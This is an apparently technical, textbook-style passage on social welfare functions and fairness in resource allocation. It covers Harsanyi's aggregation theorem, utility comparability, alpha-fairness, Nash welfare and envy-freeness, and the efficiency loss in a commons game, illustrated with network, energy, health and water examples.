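Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish two objections to the theorem. Sen objects that it lacks an independent concept of individual utility, so it can't show that social welfare is the sum of individual utilities. Weymark objects that using these particular utilities is only a convention. If none are negative, we could square everyone's utilities without changing anyone's preferences, but the same social ranking would no longer be given by their sum.

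Greaves replies that welfare had no exact scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. People could say that one life went better than another long before they could say how much better. Greaves compares this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another, which could refer to side length, face area or volume. If "welfare" was similarly vague, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale that lotteries provide. Few other scales are available. One proposal is to count the smallest steps in happiness between two states, and another is to wait for neuroscience to supply a natural unit.

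Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent measure of welfare and work out what follows. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. If $z_i$ is person $i$'s welfare, the observer's utility must then satisfy

$$f(z_1 + \dots + z_n) = f_1(z_1) + \dots + f_n(z_n).$$

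The left side is some increasing function of total welfare, because that is how the observer ranks riskless outcomes. The right side is the weighted sum of individual lottery utilities that Harsanyi's theorem requires. If welfare levels can vary freely enough, the two sides are equal only when all the functions are straight lines with the same slope. Square roots fail, for example, because welfare levels of 9 and 0 have the same total as 4.5 and 4.5, but the square roots add up to 3 for the first pair and 4.24 for the second. Lottery utilities must therefore measure welfare, apart from the choice of unit and zero, so anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

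A critic can still deny that a ranking by total welfare extends to lotteries in this way. But suppose someone's lottery utility is the square root of their welfare. They prefer a certain welfare of 4 to a coin flip between 9 and 0, while a planner who maximises expected total welfare would choose the coin flip, because its average is 4.5. If nobody else is affected, the planner is overruling the only person with a stake in the choice. Sen and Weymark are right that the 1955 theorem doesn't by itself establish utilitarianism, but a utilitarian who treats welfare and lottery utility as different quantities must either accept overruling people in this way or give up expected utility theory for society.

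### Which comparisons justify which welfare function

A second line of research leaves risk aside and examines what we know about the utility numbers. If rescaling A's utilities, like switching from centimetres to millimetres, loses no real information, it shouldn't change which allocation is best. Sen developed this approach in 1970, and Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts extended it over the following decade. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) restates the results for engineers who design systems such as power grids.

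All the results assume a Pareto condition, under which an outcome that is better for everyone is better for society. Most also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' utilities in those two. The table gives the rest. In it, $a$ and $a_i$ are positive numbers, $b$ and $b_i$ can be any numbers, and $\bar u$ is the average utility.

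| What we can compare across agents | Changes that must not matter | Surviving welfare function | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same increasing function applied to every $u_i$ | $\min_i u_i$ | A mild equity axiom |
| Gains only | $a u_i + b_i$ | $\sum_i c_i u_i$ | Anonymity, for equal weights |
| Levels and gains | $a u_i + b$ | $\bar u + g(u_1 - \bar u, \dots, u_n - \bar u)$ | Doubling all the gaps doubles $g$; anonymity, for equal treatment |
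| Neither | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | $\prod_i (u_i - u_i^0)^{c_i}$ | A benchmark outcome with utilities $u_i^0$, and a weaker independence axiom |
| Only the zero point | $a_i u_i$ | $\prod_i u_i^{c_i}$ | All utilities positive |

Anonymity means that swapping the agents' names doesn't change the ranking. In the last two rows, anonymity makes the exponents equal, which gives Nash welfare. Separate axioms from bargaining theory lead to the same product.

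If we can compare only utility levels, we know that A is better off than B but not by how much. We can still rank options by the utility of the worst-off agent, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility leaves that agent worst off. But we can also rank them by the utility of the best-off agent, so we need an equity axiom to rule this out. Sen's version, minimal equity, requires that society's ranking not always follow the wishes of whoever will be best off under every option.

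If we can compare agents' utility gains but not their utility levels, we can still rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. Adding a separate constant to each agent's utility adds the same amount to every outcome's sum, and a common change of unit multiplies every sum by the same positive factor, so neither changes the ranking. Ranking outcomes by the minimum utility doesn't work in this case, because adding a constant to one agent's utility can change who counts as worst off, and so change the ranking.

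If agents' utilities can't be compared at all, the only rules that satisfy the usual axioms are dictatorships, which always follow one agent's preferences. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies whenever there are more than two options. Shilov and colleagues avoid this result by letting the ranking depend on a benchmark, such as the outcome with no agreement. Subtracting the benchmark makes each agent's zero point irrelevant, and multiplying the gains makes their units irrelevant. In the example with A and B, adding 1 to B's utility made the product favour giving A everything. If the benchmark is that nobody gets anything, B's benchmark utility also rises by 1, so the best split stays equal.

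If we can compare both levels and gains, many functions survive. One is a weighted average of mean utility and the lowest utility,

$$W = (1-\gamma)\,\bar u + \gamma \min_i u_i, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

For A and B with their original rates of 4 and 1, this favours giving A everything when $\gamma$ is below 0.6. Above 0.6, it favours giving A a fifth of the resource and B the rest, which gives both agents a utility of 0.8.

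Another axiom, separability, rules out such compromises. It requires that agents who are indifferent between the options have no influence on the ranking. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1/2 and two agents would have utilities of 6 and 2 under one plan and 3 and 4 under another, while a third agent has the same utility under both. If the third agent's utility is 10, the second plan scores higher, 4.33 against 4. If it is 0, the first plan scores higher, 1.33 against 1.17. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that separability, together with anonymity, minimal equity and a strong Pareto condition, leaves only two kinds of rule. One ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities, except possibly when there are ties. The other ranks them by the lowest utility, with ties broken by the utility of the second-worst-off agent, and so on.

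Even when we can compare levels, we still have to choose which levels to compare. Shilov and colleagues discuss solar generators that have to cut their output because the grid can't carry it all. Suppose two generators could produce 10 and 5 kilowatts but the line can take only 9. If generators count as equally badly off when they lose the same amount, each cuts 3. If they count as equal when they lose the same fraction, they cut 4 and 2. If they count as equal when they export the same amount, they cut 5.5 and 0.5. Each plan maximises the minimum level under its own measure. Minimising total cuts gives no reason to prefer any of the three when both generators load the grid equally. On real grids, minimising total cuts can shut down the generators farthest from the main grid first.

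If we can compare only gains in utility, we can say that one improvement in total utility is twice as large as another, but not that total utility rose by 20 percent. The price of fairness is also a percentage of a total, so the same limit applies. At the mast, proportional fairness reduces the total from 100 to 62.5, a loss of 37.5 percent. Adding 100 to each user's utility makes the totals 300 and 262.5, a loss of 12.5 percent. The 37.5 percent figure is meaningful because data rates have a natural zero, which most measures of satisfaction lack.

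Shilov and colleagues say that a designer can also use these results in reverse, by starting with a function and working out what information it requires. A designer who wants to maximise the sum has to collect enough information to make gains comparable. A designer may also decide on principle to ignore a comparison that is available. The results show which functions are consistent with a given judgement about comparability, but they don't determine that judgement.

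### When agents can pay each other

Money can make the sum relevant even if we cannot compare people's welfare. Suppose agent $i$'s utility is $v_i(x) + m_i$, where $v_i(x)$ is the value of allocation $x$ to that agent in euros and $m_i$ is the agent's money. An extra euro then adds the same amount to an agent's utility however much money the agent already has. If agents can also pay each other freely, every Pareto efficient outcome maximises the sum of the $v_i$.

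To see why, suppose A values the whole resource at 4 euros, B values it at 1 euro, and each has half. A's half is worth 2 euros to A, and B's half is worth 50 cents to B. If A buys B's half for 1 euro, both are better off, because A now has 3 euros of value after paying and B has 1 euro. They can make a similar trade whenever B has any of the resource, so an outcome is efficient only if A has all of it. More generally, with any number of agents, if another allocation has a higher total value, those who gain from the change can compensate those who lose and still have something left over.

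This is consistent with the earlier warning about units, because we measure each agent's utility in euros without comparing what a euro does for A with what it does for B. Ng notes more generally, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that economists can study Pareto efficiency without comparing people's utilities but can't settle questions about distribution that way.

The payment also matters. Without it, a planner could give A the whole resource and leave B with nothing. The outcome would be efficient and have the greatest total value, but B would be 50 cents worse off than under an equal split. A rise in total value shows only that everyone could gain with suitable payments.

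If the payments do take place, maximising the sum, the product or the minimum requires giving A the resource, because this creates the most value to share. Maximising the product or the minimum also requires A to pay B 2 euros, which leaves them with 2 each. Without payments, maximising the minimum would have left them with only 0.8 each.

The result depends on people being able to pay. If B owns the whole resource and A has only 50 cents, A can buy at most half of it. The total value is then 2.5 instead of 4, but the outcome is still efficient because A has no money left to offer. For large sums, a euro is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so utility isn't linear in money. A high valuation may then reflect wealth instead of need, a concern Floyd and Allman raised about charging for Internet congestion.

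### Two readings of a sum of logarithms

Proportional fairness maximises $\sum_i \log x_i$, and people often disagree about whether this amounts to maximising total utility. The answer depends on whose preferences the logarithm represents, which affects the justification for the allocation but not the allocation itself. If each agent's own utility is $\log x_i$, so that it gains less from every further unit, the planner is adding up utilities in the ordinary way. If each agent's utility is $x_i$, and the planner applies the logarithm because gains to those with less matter more, the planner is maximising Nash welfare.

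Claims about diminishing returns are factual and can be tested. A planner who says that water does less good on a wet field can check by measuring crop yields. A planner who cares about inequality needs a moral argument instead, as Atkinson did when he used the same family of curves to judge incomes. The first planner adds utilities, which requires comparable gains. The second applies an alpha-fair curve to utilities before adding them, which requires a meaningful zero unless $\alpha$ is 0. If $\alpha$ is neither 0 nor 1, the second planner needs comparable units too.

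The price of fairness also depends on how utility is interpreted. In the network with two links and three flows, proportional fairness gives a total utility 17 percent below the maximum if utility is the data rate. If utility is the logarithm of the rate, there is no loss, because proportional fairness maximises total utility.

Mixing up the readings can lead a planner to count the same concern twice. Suppose an engineer at the mast finds that users' utility is the square root of their data rate. Maximising the sum of these utilities gives rates of 80 and 5. If the engineer then takes the square root of each utility for fairness, the objective becomes the sum of the fourth roots of the rates, which is the alpha-fair objective with $\alpha = 3/4$, and the rates become about 61 and 10. This is reasonable if the engineer believes both that returns diminish and that inequality is bad, but it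 is a mistake if the second square root was meant to represent diminishing returns, because the first already does.

Choices under risk can show which reading a planner has in mind. Suppose two agents can each have 4 units for certain, or can take a single coin flip that gives both of them 9 or both of them 1. If their utility is logarithmic, they prefer the certain 4, and so does a planner who maximises the expected sum of logarithms. If their utility is linear, both prefer the coin flip, because its average is 5. The same planner would choose the certain 4, which goes against both agents' wishes and violates Harsanyi's third premise. The planner could respect their wishes by taking the logarithm of each agent's *expected* amount. That planner would also prefer a coin flip to giving the good to one agent outright in Diamond's example, and would therefore violate the independence axiom.

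## What other welfare functions are there, and how is the degree of fairness set?

A planner who rejects one of Harsanyi's premises needs a replacement for the sum of utilities. The main alternatives are the lowest utility, sums that weight agents by rank, rules that switch between the sum and the minimum, and the product of utilities. Most of these do not fix the degree of fairness, so the planner also has to choose it.

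### The lowest utility

The egalitarian rule scores an allocation by the utility of its worst-off agent, $W = \min_i u_i$. Its best-known defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member they would be. As *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* summarises the argument, no rational person would accept a policy that left them at the bottom unless every other policy would have left them even worse off.

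Harsanyi drew a different conclusion from a similar thought experiment. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the policy with the highest average utility. In the triage example, treating patient A leaves the two patients with 15 and 1 life years, and treating patient B leaves them with 10 and 4. Harsanyi's chooser would treat A because the average is 8 life years rather than 7, while Rawls's would treat B because the worse-off patient gets 4 life years rather than 1.

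The dispute is about how cautious it is reasonable to be, and maximising the minimum can be extremely cautious. Suppose the far user at the radio mast could get at most 1 megabit per second instead of 25. Maximising the minimum would give each user 0.99 megabits per second, so total output would fall from 100 to about 2. Rawls intended the principle only for the design of social institutions, and only for goods that any rational person would want.

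A lexicographic refinement of maximin maximises the lowest utility, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. It therefore ranks utilities of 1, 7 and 8 above 1, 3 and 5, which maximin treats as equal. Any gain for the worst-off agent, however small, still outweighs any loss to agents who remain better off.

### Weights that depend on rank

A less extreme rule counts everyone but gives more weight to agents who are worse off. If $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility and $u_{(n)}$ the highest, the rule is

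$$W = w_1 u_{(1)} + \dots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0.$$

Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on $u_{(1)}$ gives the minimum. Economists call these functions generalised Gini functions, after the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality based on the gaps between all pairs of agents. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group has everything. For a study of food banks, Eisenhandler and Tzur multiplied total utility by one minus this coefficient. The result simplifies to

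$$W = \sum_i u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j} |u_i - u_j|.$$

With three agents, this is a rank-weighted sum with weights of 5/3, 1 and 1/3, so a unit of utility counts five times as much for the worst-off agent as for the best-off.

This rule is practical because it measures everything in units of utility and standard software for linear problems can handle it. But the weights depend only on an agent's position, so an agent with a utility of 11 gets the same weight as one with 1,000 if both are second of two. Also, because the food-bank rule's weights are evenly spaced, moving a unit from the richest of three agents to the middle one raises the score by 2/3, as much as moving a unit from the middle agent to the poorest. A planner can fix that by making the weights steeper at the bottom, but then has to decide how steep.

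A small change in the weights of a rank-weighted sum can also move the allocation from one extreme to another. With two agents, the food-bank rule counts a unit for the worse-off agent three times as much as one for the better-off agent. At the mast, each megabit for the far user takes 4 from the near user. Because 4 is more than the weight ratio of 3, the planner gives the near user everything. If the ratio is above 4, the planner equalises the rates at 20. If it is exactly 4, these two allocations and all the splits between them tie.

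### Switching between the sum and the minimum

Alan Williams and Richard Cookson proposed rules for two people that use one criterion up to a threshold and another beyond it. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* describes the version that Hooker and Williams extended to any number of agents in 2012:

$$W_\Delta = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_i \max\{u_i - \Delta,\; u_{\min}\}.$$

For two agents, this equals the sum of utilities if their utilities differ by at least $\Delta$, and $2u_{\min} + \Delta$ otherwise. The aim is to help the worst-off until others would lose too much utility.

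In the triage example, treating A scores 16 for any $\Delta$ up to 14, because the patients end up 14 years apart. Treating B leaves them 6 years apart, so it scores $8 + \Delta$ for any $\Delta$ above 6. The planner therefore treats A if $\Delta$ is below 8 and B if it is above. An alpha-fair planner would switch patients at an $\alpha$ of about 0.30. A hospital board could discuss whether a gap of 8 life years is a sensible threshold, but would have little basis for judging whether 0.30 is a sensible value of $\alpha$.

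With two agents, a planner following this rule always chooses either the greatest sum or the greatest minimum. At the mast, the planner switches from rates of 100 and 0 to rates of 20 and 20 when $\Delta$ passes 60, which is the amount by which equal rates reduce total output.

With three or more agents, other problems appear. If $\Delta$ is 3 and the worst-off agent has 0, the score is 6 whether the other two have 1 and 2 or 3 and 3, because the function counts anyone within $\Delta$ of the lowest utility as having that utility. The score can even fall when utility is transferred to a poorer agent, which violates the Pigou-Dalton principle. With the same $\Delta$, utilities of 0, 2 and 5 score 8, but moving one unit from the third agent to the second gives 0, 3 and 4, which score only 7.

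*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* addresses the first problem by maximising a series of functions. The planner uses the Hooker-Williams function to determine the lowest utility, then a second function to determine the next-lowest, and continues until the next agent's utility is more than $\Delta$ above the lowest, so everyone within the threshold now matters. The new functions can still violate the Pigou-Dalton principle, but they satisfy Chateauneuf and Moyes's weaker condition on transfers between whole groups.

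### The product of utilities

Nash welfare, the product $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n$, comes from a theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a deal. He set each person's utility to zero if they fail to agree, and allowed lotteries, so any mixture of two possible bargains is also possible. He required the solution to meet four conditions.

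1. **Efficiency:** no other possible bargain is better for both.
2. **Symmetry:** if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible utilities unchanged, both get the same utility.
3. **Independence:** if some bargains become unavailable but the solution is still possible, it remains the solution.
4. **Scale:** multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the bargain.

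Only the bargain with the greatest product meets all four. To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that this bargain gives each person a utility of 1. No possible bargain can then have utilities totalling more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a bargain would raise the product above 1. The possible bargains therefore all fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If every point in the square were possible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when only the original bargains are possible.

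The same line shows why maximising the product is the same as proportional fairness. In the original units, where $u^*$ is the bargain with the greatest product, every possible bargain satisfies

$$\frac{u_1}{u_1^*} + \frac{u_2}{u_2^*} \le 2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{u_1 - u_1^*}{u_1^*} + \frac{u_2 - u_2^*}{u_2^*} \le 0.$$

The second form is the test for proportional fairness, in which total percentage gains never exceed total percentage losses. Conversely, if the ratios $u_i/u_i^*$ average at most 1, their product is at most 1, so no other bargain has a greater product of utilities. Both steps work for any number of agents.

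In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a lower product. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by 14 percent and raises Jack's by 25 percent.

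The best argument for the product is the scale condition, which lets a planner use the product without knowing whether Bill's units are larger than Jack's. The main objection, made in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, is that judging fairness requires the comparisons this condition rules out. The product also preserves any unfair advantage that people start with. If two people split 10 euros, but without a deal one would get 6 and the other nothing, they divide the remaining 4 equally and end up with 8 and 2.

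In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that another reasonable set of axioms leads to a different unique solution. It gives every agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If a long flow uses two links, each shared with one short flow, and any flow could reach a rate of 1 by itself, this solution gives each flow 1/2. Maximizing Nash's product instead gives the long flow 1/3 and each short flow 2/3. The equal-fraction rule fails badly when one agent can gain only if the others gain nothing, because then nobody gains anything.

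### Envy over goods that can't be split

The product has a further advantage when the goods are indivisible. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in the Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Celine, 2025) describes a case with two goods, each worth 100 to agent A and 1 to agent B. Maximising the sum gives both goods to A, for a total of 200. Maximising the product gives each agent one good, for a total of 101.

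An allocation of indivisible goods cannot always avoid envy, since two agents may want the same single good. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one agent to envy another only if removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. Giving both goods to A fails this standard, because removing one still leaves A with a good and B with nothing.

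With four such goods instead of two, maximising the minimum fails as well.

| Planner maximises | Goods for A | Goods for B | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha = 0$) | 4 | 0 | No |
| Sum of square roots ($\alpha = 1/2$) | 4 | 0 | No |
| Product ($\alpha = 1$) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Sum of $-1/u_i$ ($\alpha = 2$) | 1 | 3 | No |
| Minimum ($\alpha = \infty$) | 1 | 3 | No |

Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that maximising the product always gives an allocation that is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. The theorem assumes additive values, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. (If every allocation leaves someone with zero utility, the planner first gives as many agents as possible a positive utility, then maximises the product among them.)

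Efficiency is immediate, because a gain that harms nobody raises the product. For envy, suppose agent $i$ would still envy agent $j$ after the removal of any one good from $j$'s bundle. Write $A_i$ and $A_j$ for their bundles and $v_i$ and $v_j$ for their values. Among $j$'s goods that $i$ values, choose the good $g$ that costs $j$ the least per unit of value to $i$, and give it to $i$. This raises the product if

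$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)}\,\bigl[v_i(A_i) + v_i(g)\bigr] < v_j(A_j).$$

The fraction is at most $v_j(A_j)/v_i(A_j)$, because $g$ has the lowest such ratio in the bundle. The bracket is less than $v_i(A_j)$, because $i$ envies $j$ even without $g$. Multiplying these two bounds gives the inequality, so an allocation with that much envy can't have the greatest product.

A simple draft, in which agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good, also limits envy to one good, but the result may be inefficient, and achieving both properties is harder. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) studied every rule that maximises a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$, where $f$ is increasing and continuous for positive utilities. They proved that only the logarithm, and so only the product, guarantees envy-freeness up to one good, even when each agent values all the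 goods equally. If all agents also gave the whole set of goods the same total value, any strictly concave $f$ would work. The product is therefore special because rescaling an agent's utilities does not change which allocation maximises it.

Other functions work if all values are whole numbers. One is $\log(u+1)$, which narrowly passes Celine's two-good case. Giving each agent one good makes the product of the two $u+1$ terms $101 \times 2 = 202$, while giving both to A makes it $201 \times 1 = 201$. If we divide all the values by ten, maximizing the same function gives both goods to A.

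Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, showed that even if the fairness standard is weakened to permit envy up to a hundred goods, or any other fixed number, the product is still the only continuous, strictly increasing welfare function that guarantees it. Their proof uses so many identical goods that a fixed allowance hardly matters. Every agent must then get nearly the same number of goods, whatever units the agents use for their utilities.

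The product's worst feature is that maximizing it never leaves anyone with zero if that can be avoided, however much others lose. In an example from the 2024 paper, scaled to ten agents, the maximum gives one agent 10 and the other nine 1 each, for a total of 19. Another allocation, also efficient and envy-free up to one good, lowers one agent from 1 to 0 but raises eight others from 1 to at least 9, for a total of 83. Maximizing the product doesn't reliably protect the worst-off either. Utilities of 0.001, 1 and 1 have a higher product than 0.09, 0.1 and 0.1. Celine reports that with three or more agents, maximizing the product can leave the lowest utility arbitrarily far below the best achievable minimum.

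Spliddit, a free website for dividing goods, adopted the product in May 2016. A user dividing an inheritance had tested the old method with three people and five equally valued goods, and asked why it gave one person three goods and the others one each. The product gives two people two goods each and the third person one. Caragiannis and colleagues call it "arguably, the ultimate solution" for such problems. The survey *Fair Division* (2020) considers this a little strong, because finding the greatest product is NP-hard. This difficulty matters little for family-sized problems, since the program by Caragiannis and colleagues handles 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. For larger problems, *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) gives an algorithm that secures both properties without finding the greatest product, and runs quickly when the values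 are not too large.

### Choosing by the loss of total

Nash's axioms single out $\alpha = 1$, but a planner who can compare utilities may want more or less equality than that. The planner can compute the allocation for several values of $\alpha$ and choose the fairest one whose loss of total utility is tolerable.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* gives the example of an aggregator, a company that buys electricity on behalf of small users and decides how much to buy and how to divide it among them. The price rises with the total amount bought. A user's surplus is the value of their electricity minus their payment. The last two columns here are calculated from the published surpluses.

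| $\alpha$ | User 1's surplus | User 2's surplus | Loss of total | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 3.38 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 | 3.00 | 3% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 12% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 26% | 0.87 |
| $\infty$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 47% | 1 |

An aggregator that accepts a loss of up to 15 percent would choose $\alpha = 1$ from this table. The people who bear the loss can understand such a limit. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/2 nearly doubles user 1's surplus for a loss of only 3 percent. The worst-case bounds for agents with equal best cases would have been a poor guide here, because these users' best cases are far apart.

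The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how much electricity the aggregator buys and who gets it. At $\alpha = 0$ it buys 1.31 units and gives user 2 most of them. To equalise the surpluses, it buys only 0.90 units, which keeps the price down, and gives user 1 more than three times as much as user 2. Someone who thinks fairness means equal amounts of electricity would choose an $\alpha$ between 1 and 2.

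In larger simulations with two classes of users, the class willing to pay less for electricity got almost none when the aggregator maximised total surplus. Under proportional fairness, both classes got nearly equal amounts.

### Choosing by a threshold

The threshold $\Delta$ is easier to interpret than $\alpha$, but its effects can still be hard to predict. For the two energy users, any $\Delta$ below 1.70 leaves the surpluses at 0.28 and 3.38, and any $\Delta$ above 1.70 equalises them. Equalising reduces the total surplus by 1.70, so for two users the threshold is a tolerated loss in different units.

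With more groups, the result depends heavily on which version of the rule is used. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* applies both versions to a health budget for 33 groups of patients, using old cost data that its authors warn against treating as medical advice. Twelve groups need kidney dialysis, which yields few life years for its cost. At $\Delta = 0$, none of these groups gets dialysis, and patients average 7.54 quality-adjusted life years.

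Under the Hooker-Williams rule, most of the dialysis groups get treatment only once $\Delta$ reaches about 5.6 years. Under the newer version, ten of the twelve get it at a $\Delta$ of 1 year, and the average falls by only 4 percent, to 7.23. Above 13 years, the average drops to 5.94 and even the pacemaker patients lose their treatment. A board that agreed on a threshold of one year would therefore fund dialysis for most of these patients under the newer version and for none under the Hooker-Williams rule. It should look at the resulting treatments before it commits to a threshold.

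### Checking or requiring a fairness index

Engineers often try several values of $\alpha$, compute Jain's index for each result, and keep the value whose index looks acceptable. In the energy example, a target index of 0.8 would give $\alpha = 2$ and a 26 percent loss, while the 15 percent limit on losses gave $\alpha = 1$.

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, replace this trial and error with a direct requirement. The planner maximises the original total subject to

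$$(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\sqrt{n})\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2} \;\le\; \sum_i u_i, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le 1.$$

This is the same as requiring Jain's index to be at least $(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\sqrt{n})^2/n$. For ten agents, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ means an index of at least 0.43. Raising $\varepsilon$ only removes options, so the greatest possible total can never rise as the requirement gets stricter. A planner can therefore find the strictest requirement that keeps the total acceptable by repeatedly halving the range of $\varepsilon$. Under alpha-fairness, the total can rise as $\alpha$ increases, as Wang's network with two long flows showed.

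But requiring a minimum index can waste resources, just as maximising the index can. When the second link has capacity 2, every allocation that fills both links has an index below 0.78, so a planner who requires at least 0.9 must leave capacity idle. Shilov and colleagues warn against using indices as objectives for the same reason. Indices are safer as a check on an allocation that the planner chose another way.

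### Deciding first what can be compared

All three methods assume that we can compare utilities across agents. Shilov and colleagues recommend that a designer examine that assumption first, because it narrows the choice of welfare function.

In Shilov and colleagues' water example, farmers have different crops and soils. A regulator knows that more water helps each farmer but can't reliably compare the benefits, which is a reason to maximise their product. The farmers also hold different water rights, so the regulator uses those rights $c_i$ as exponents and maximises $\prod_i (q_i x_i)^{c_i}$, where $x_i$ is a farmer's water and $q_i$ is the benefit per unit. The $q_i$ only multiply the product by a constant, so they don't affect the result, and each farmer gets water in proportion to their rights. Many places already divide irrigation water this way.

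Suppose two farmers with rights to 60 and 40 units of water share 50 units in a dry year. The regulator estimates that a unit is worth 4 to the first farmer and 1 to the second, but it is actually worth 5 to the second.

| Regulator maximises | With the wrong estimate | With the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 and 0 | 0 and 50 |
| Minimum | 10 and 40 | 27.8 and 22.2 |
| Product, with rights as exponents | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 |

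The product protects the farmers from the regulator's mistake, but it also ignores real differences in need. And it takes the rights as given, so if the original distribution was unfair, the allocation will be too.

The allocation also depends on the benchmark used to measure each farmer's gain. Shilov and colleagues use receiving no water as the benchmark and leave out upfront expenses, which a planner can't easily verify. Suppose two farmers have equal rights and both benefit by 1 per unit of water, but one has spent 10 in advance. Subtracting that expense from this farmer's gain would raise their share of the 50 units from 25 to 30, so farmers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

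In the transport example, 40 long-distance commuters drive through a junction where 40 short-distance commuters join them, and all 80 then choose between two roads into town. The travel times here are invented. The long-distance commuters need 30 minutes to reach the junction. From there, one road always takes 20 minutes. The other takes a quarter of a minute for each car on it, so without control everyone uses it and it also takes 20 minutes. Total delay is lowest when only 40 cars use it, which cuts its time to 10 minutes.

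The sum of delays doesn't determine which commuters should get the fast road. If the planner can compare only gains and losses of time, any 40 commuters can have it. If the planner can also compare total journey times, it makes sense to give the longest journey some extra weight. The long-distance commuters then get the fast road, and their journeys take 40 minutes while the others take 20. If the planner can compare neither, they can maximize the product of the time savings relative to the uncontrolled case by letting everyone use the fast road half the time. Each commuter then saves 5 minutes on average, and the average journeys take 45 and 15 minutes.

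Which comparison is right can't be settled with traffic data. Shilov and colleagues note that everyone has 24 hours in a day, which supports comparing journey times directly, but also that long-distance commuters may have accepted a longer drive in return for a bigger house, which would weaken the case for compensating them. A planner who compares journey times still has to choose how much weight to put on the longest one, although with these travel times any positive weight leads to the same assignment of roads.

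## How much total utility is lost when each agent maximises its own payoff?

Every planner discussed so far could impose the allocation it chose. When each agent instead maximises its own payoff, the loss ranges from none to almost all of the possible total utility, depending on the rules for sharing the resource.

### A commons game

Suppose $n$ users send traffic over a shared link, and each unit of traffic is worth less as the load grows. User $i$ sends $x_i$ and receives

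$$u_i = x_i(1 - T), \qquad T = x_1 + \dots + x_n.$$

*A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, includes a version of this game. The game also describes a pasture where every extra animal leaves less grass for the others.

If the other users send $t$ in total, user $i$ receives $x_i(1-t-x_i)$, which is greatest at $x_i = (1-t)/2$. Since $T = t + x_i$, this means $x_i = 1 - T$. The right side is the same for every user, so at equilibrium they all send the same amount $x$. Then $x = 1 - nx$, so $x = 1/(n+1)$ and total utility is $n/(n+1)^2$.

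A planner would maximise total utility, $T(1-T)$, by setting the load $T$ to 1/2, which gives 1/4. The equilibrium therefore achieves a fraction $4n/(n+1)^2$ of this maximum.

| Users | Load at equilibrium | Total utility | Fraction of the best | Toll that restores the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 89% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 33% | 0.45 |
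| 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4% | 0.495 |

With ten users, each sends 1/11 and each unit of traffic is worth 1/11. A user who sends a little more gains 1/11 per extra unit but loses the same amount because its existing traffic is worth less, so it has no reason to change. The other nine users together lose 9/11 per extra unit, which the first user's payoff does not include.

The Internet had a similar problem in the 1980s. *Network Optimization and Control* (Shakkottai and Srikant, 2007) describes how unrestricted transfers overloaded links and reduced the amount of data that got through. Engineers called this congestion collapse, and it led to congestion control in TCP.

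A toll can make each user's payoff include the loss its traffic causes the others. At the best load each user sends $1/(2n)$, so one user's extra traffic reduces the combined payoff of the other $n-1$ users by $(n-1)/(2n)$ per unit. If the link's owner charges this amount as a toll $p$ per unit, user $i$ receives $x_i(1-p-T)$ and chooses $x_i = 1-p-T$. At equilibrium each user sends $(1-p)/(n+1)$, which equals $1/(2n)$.

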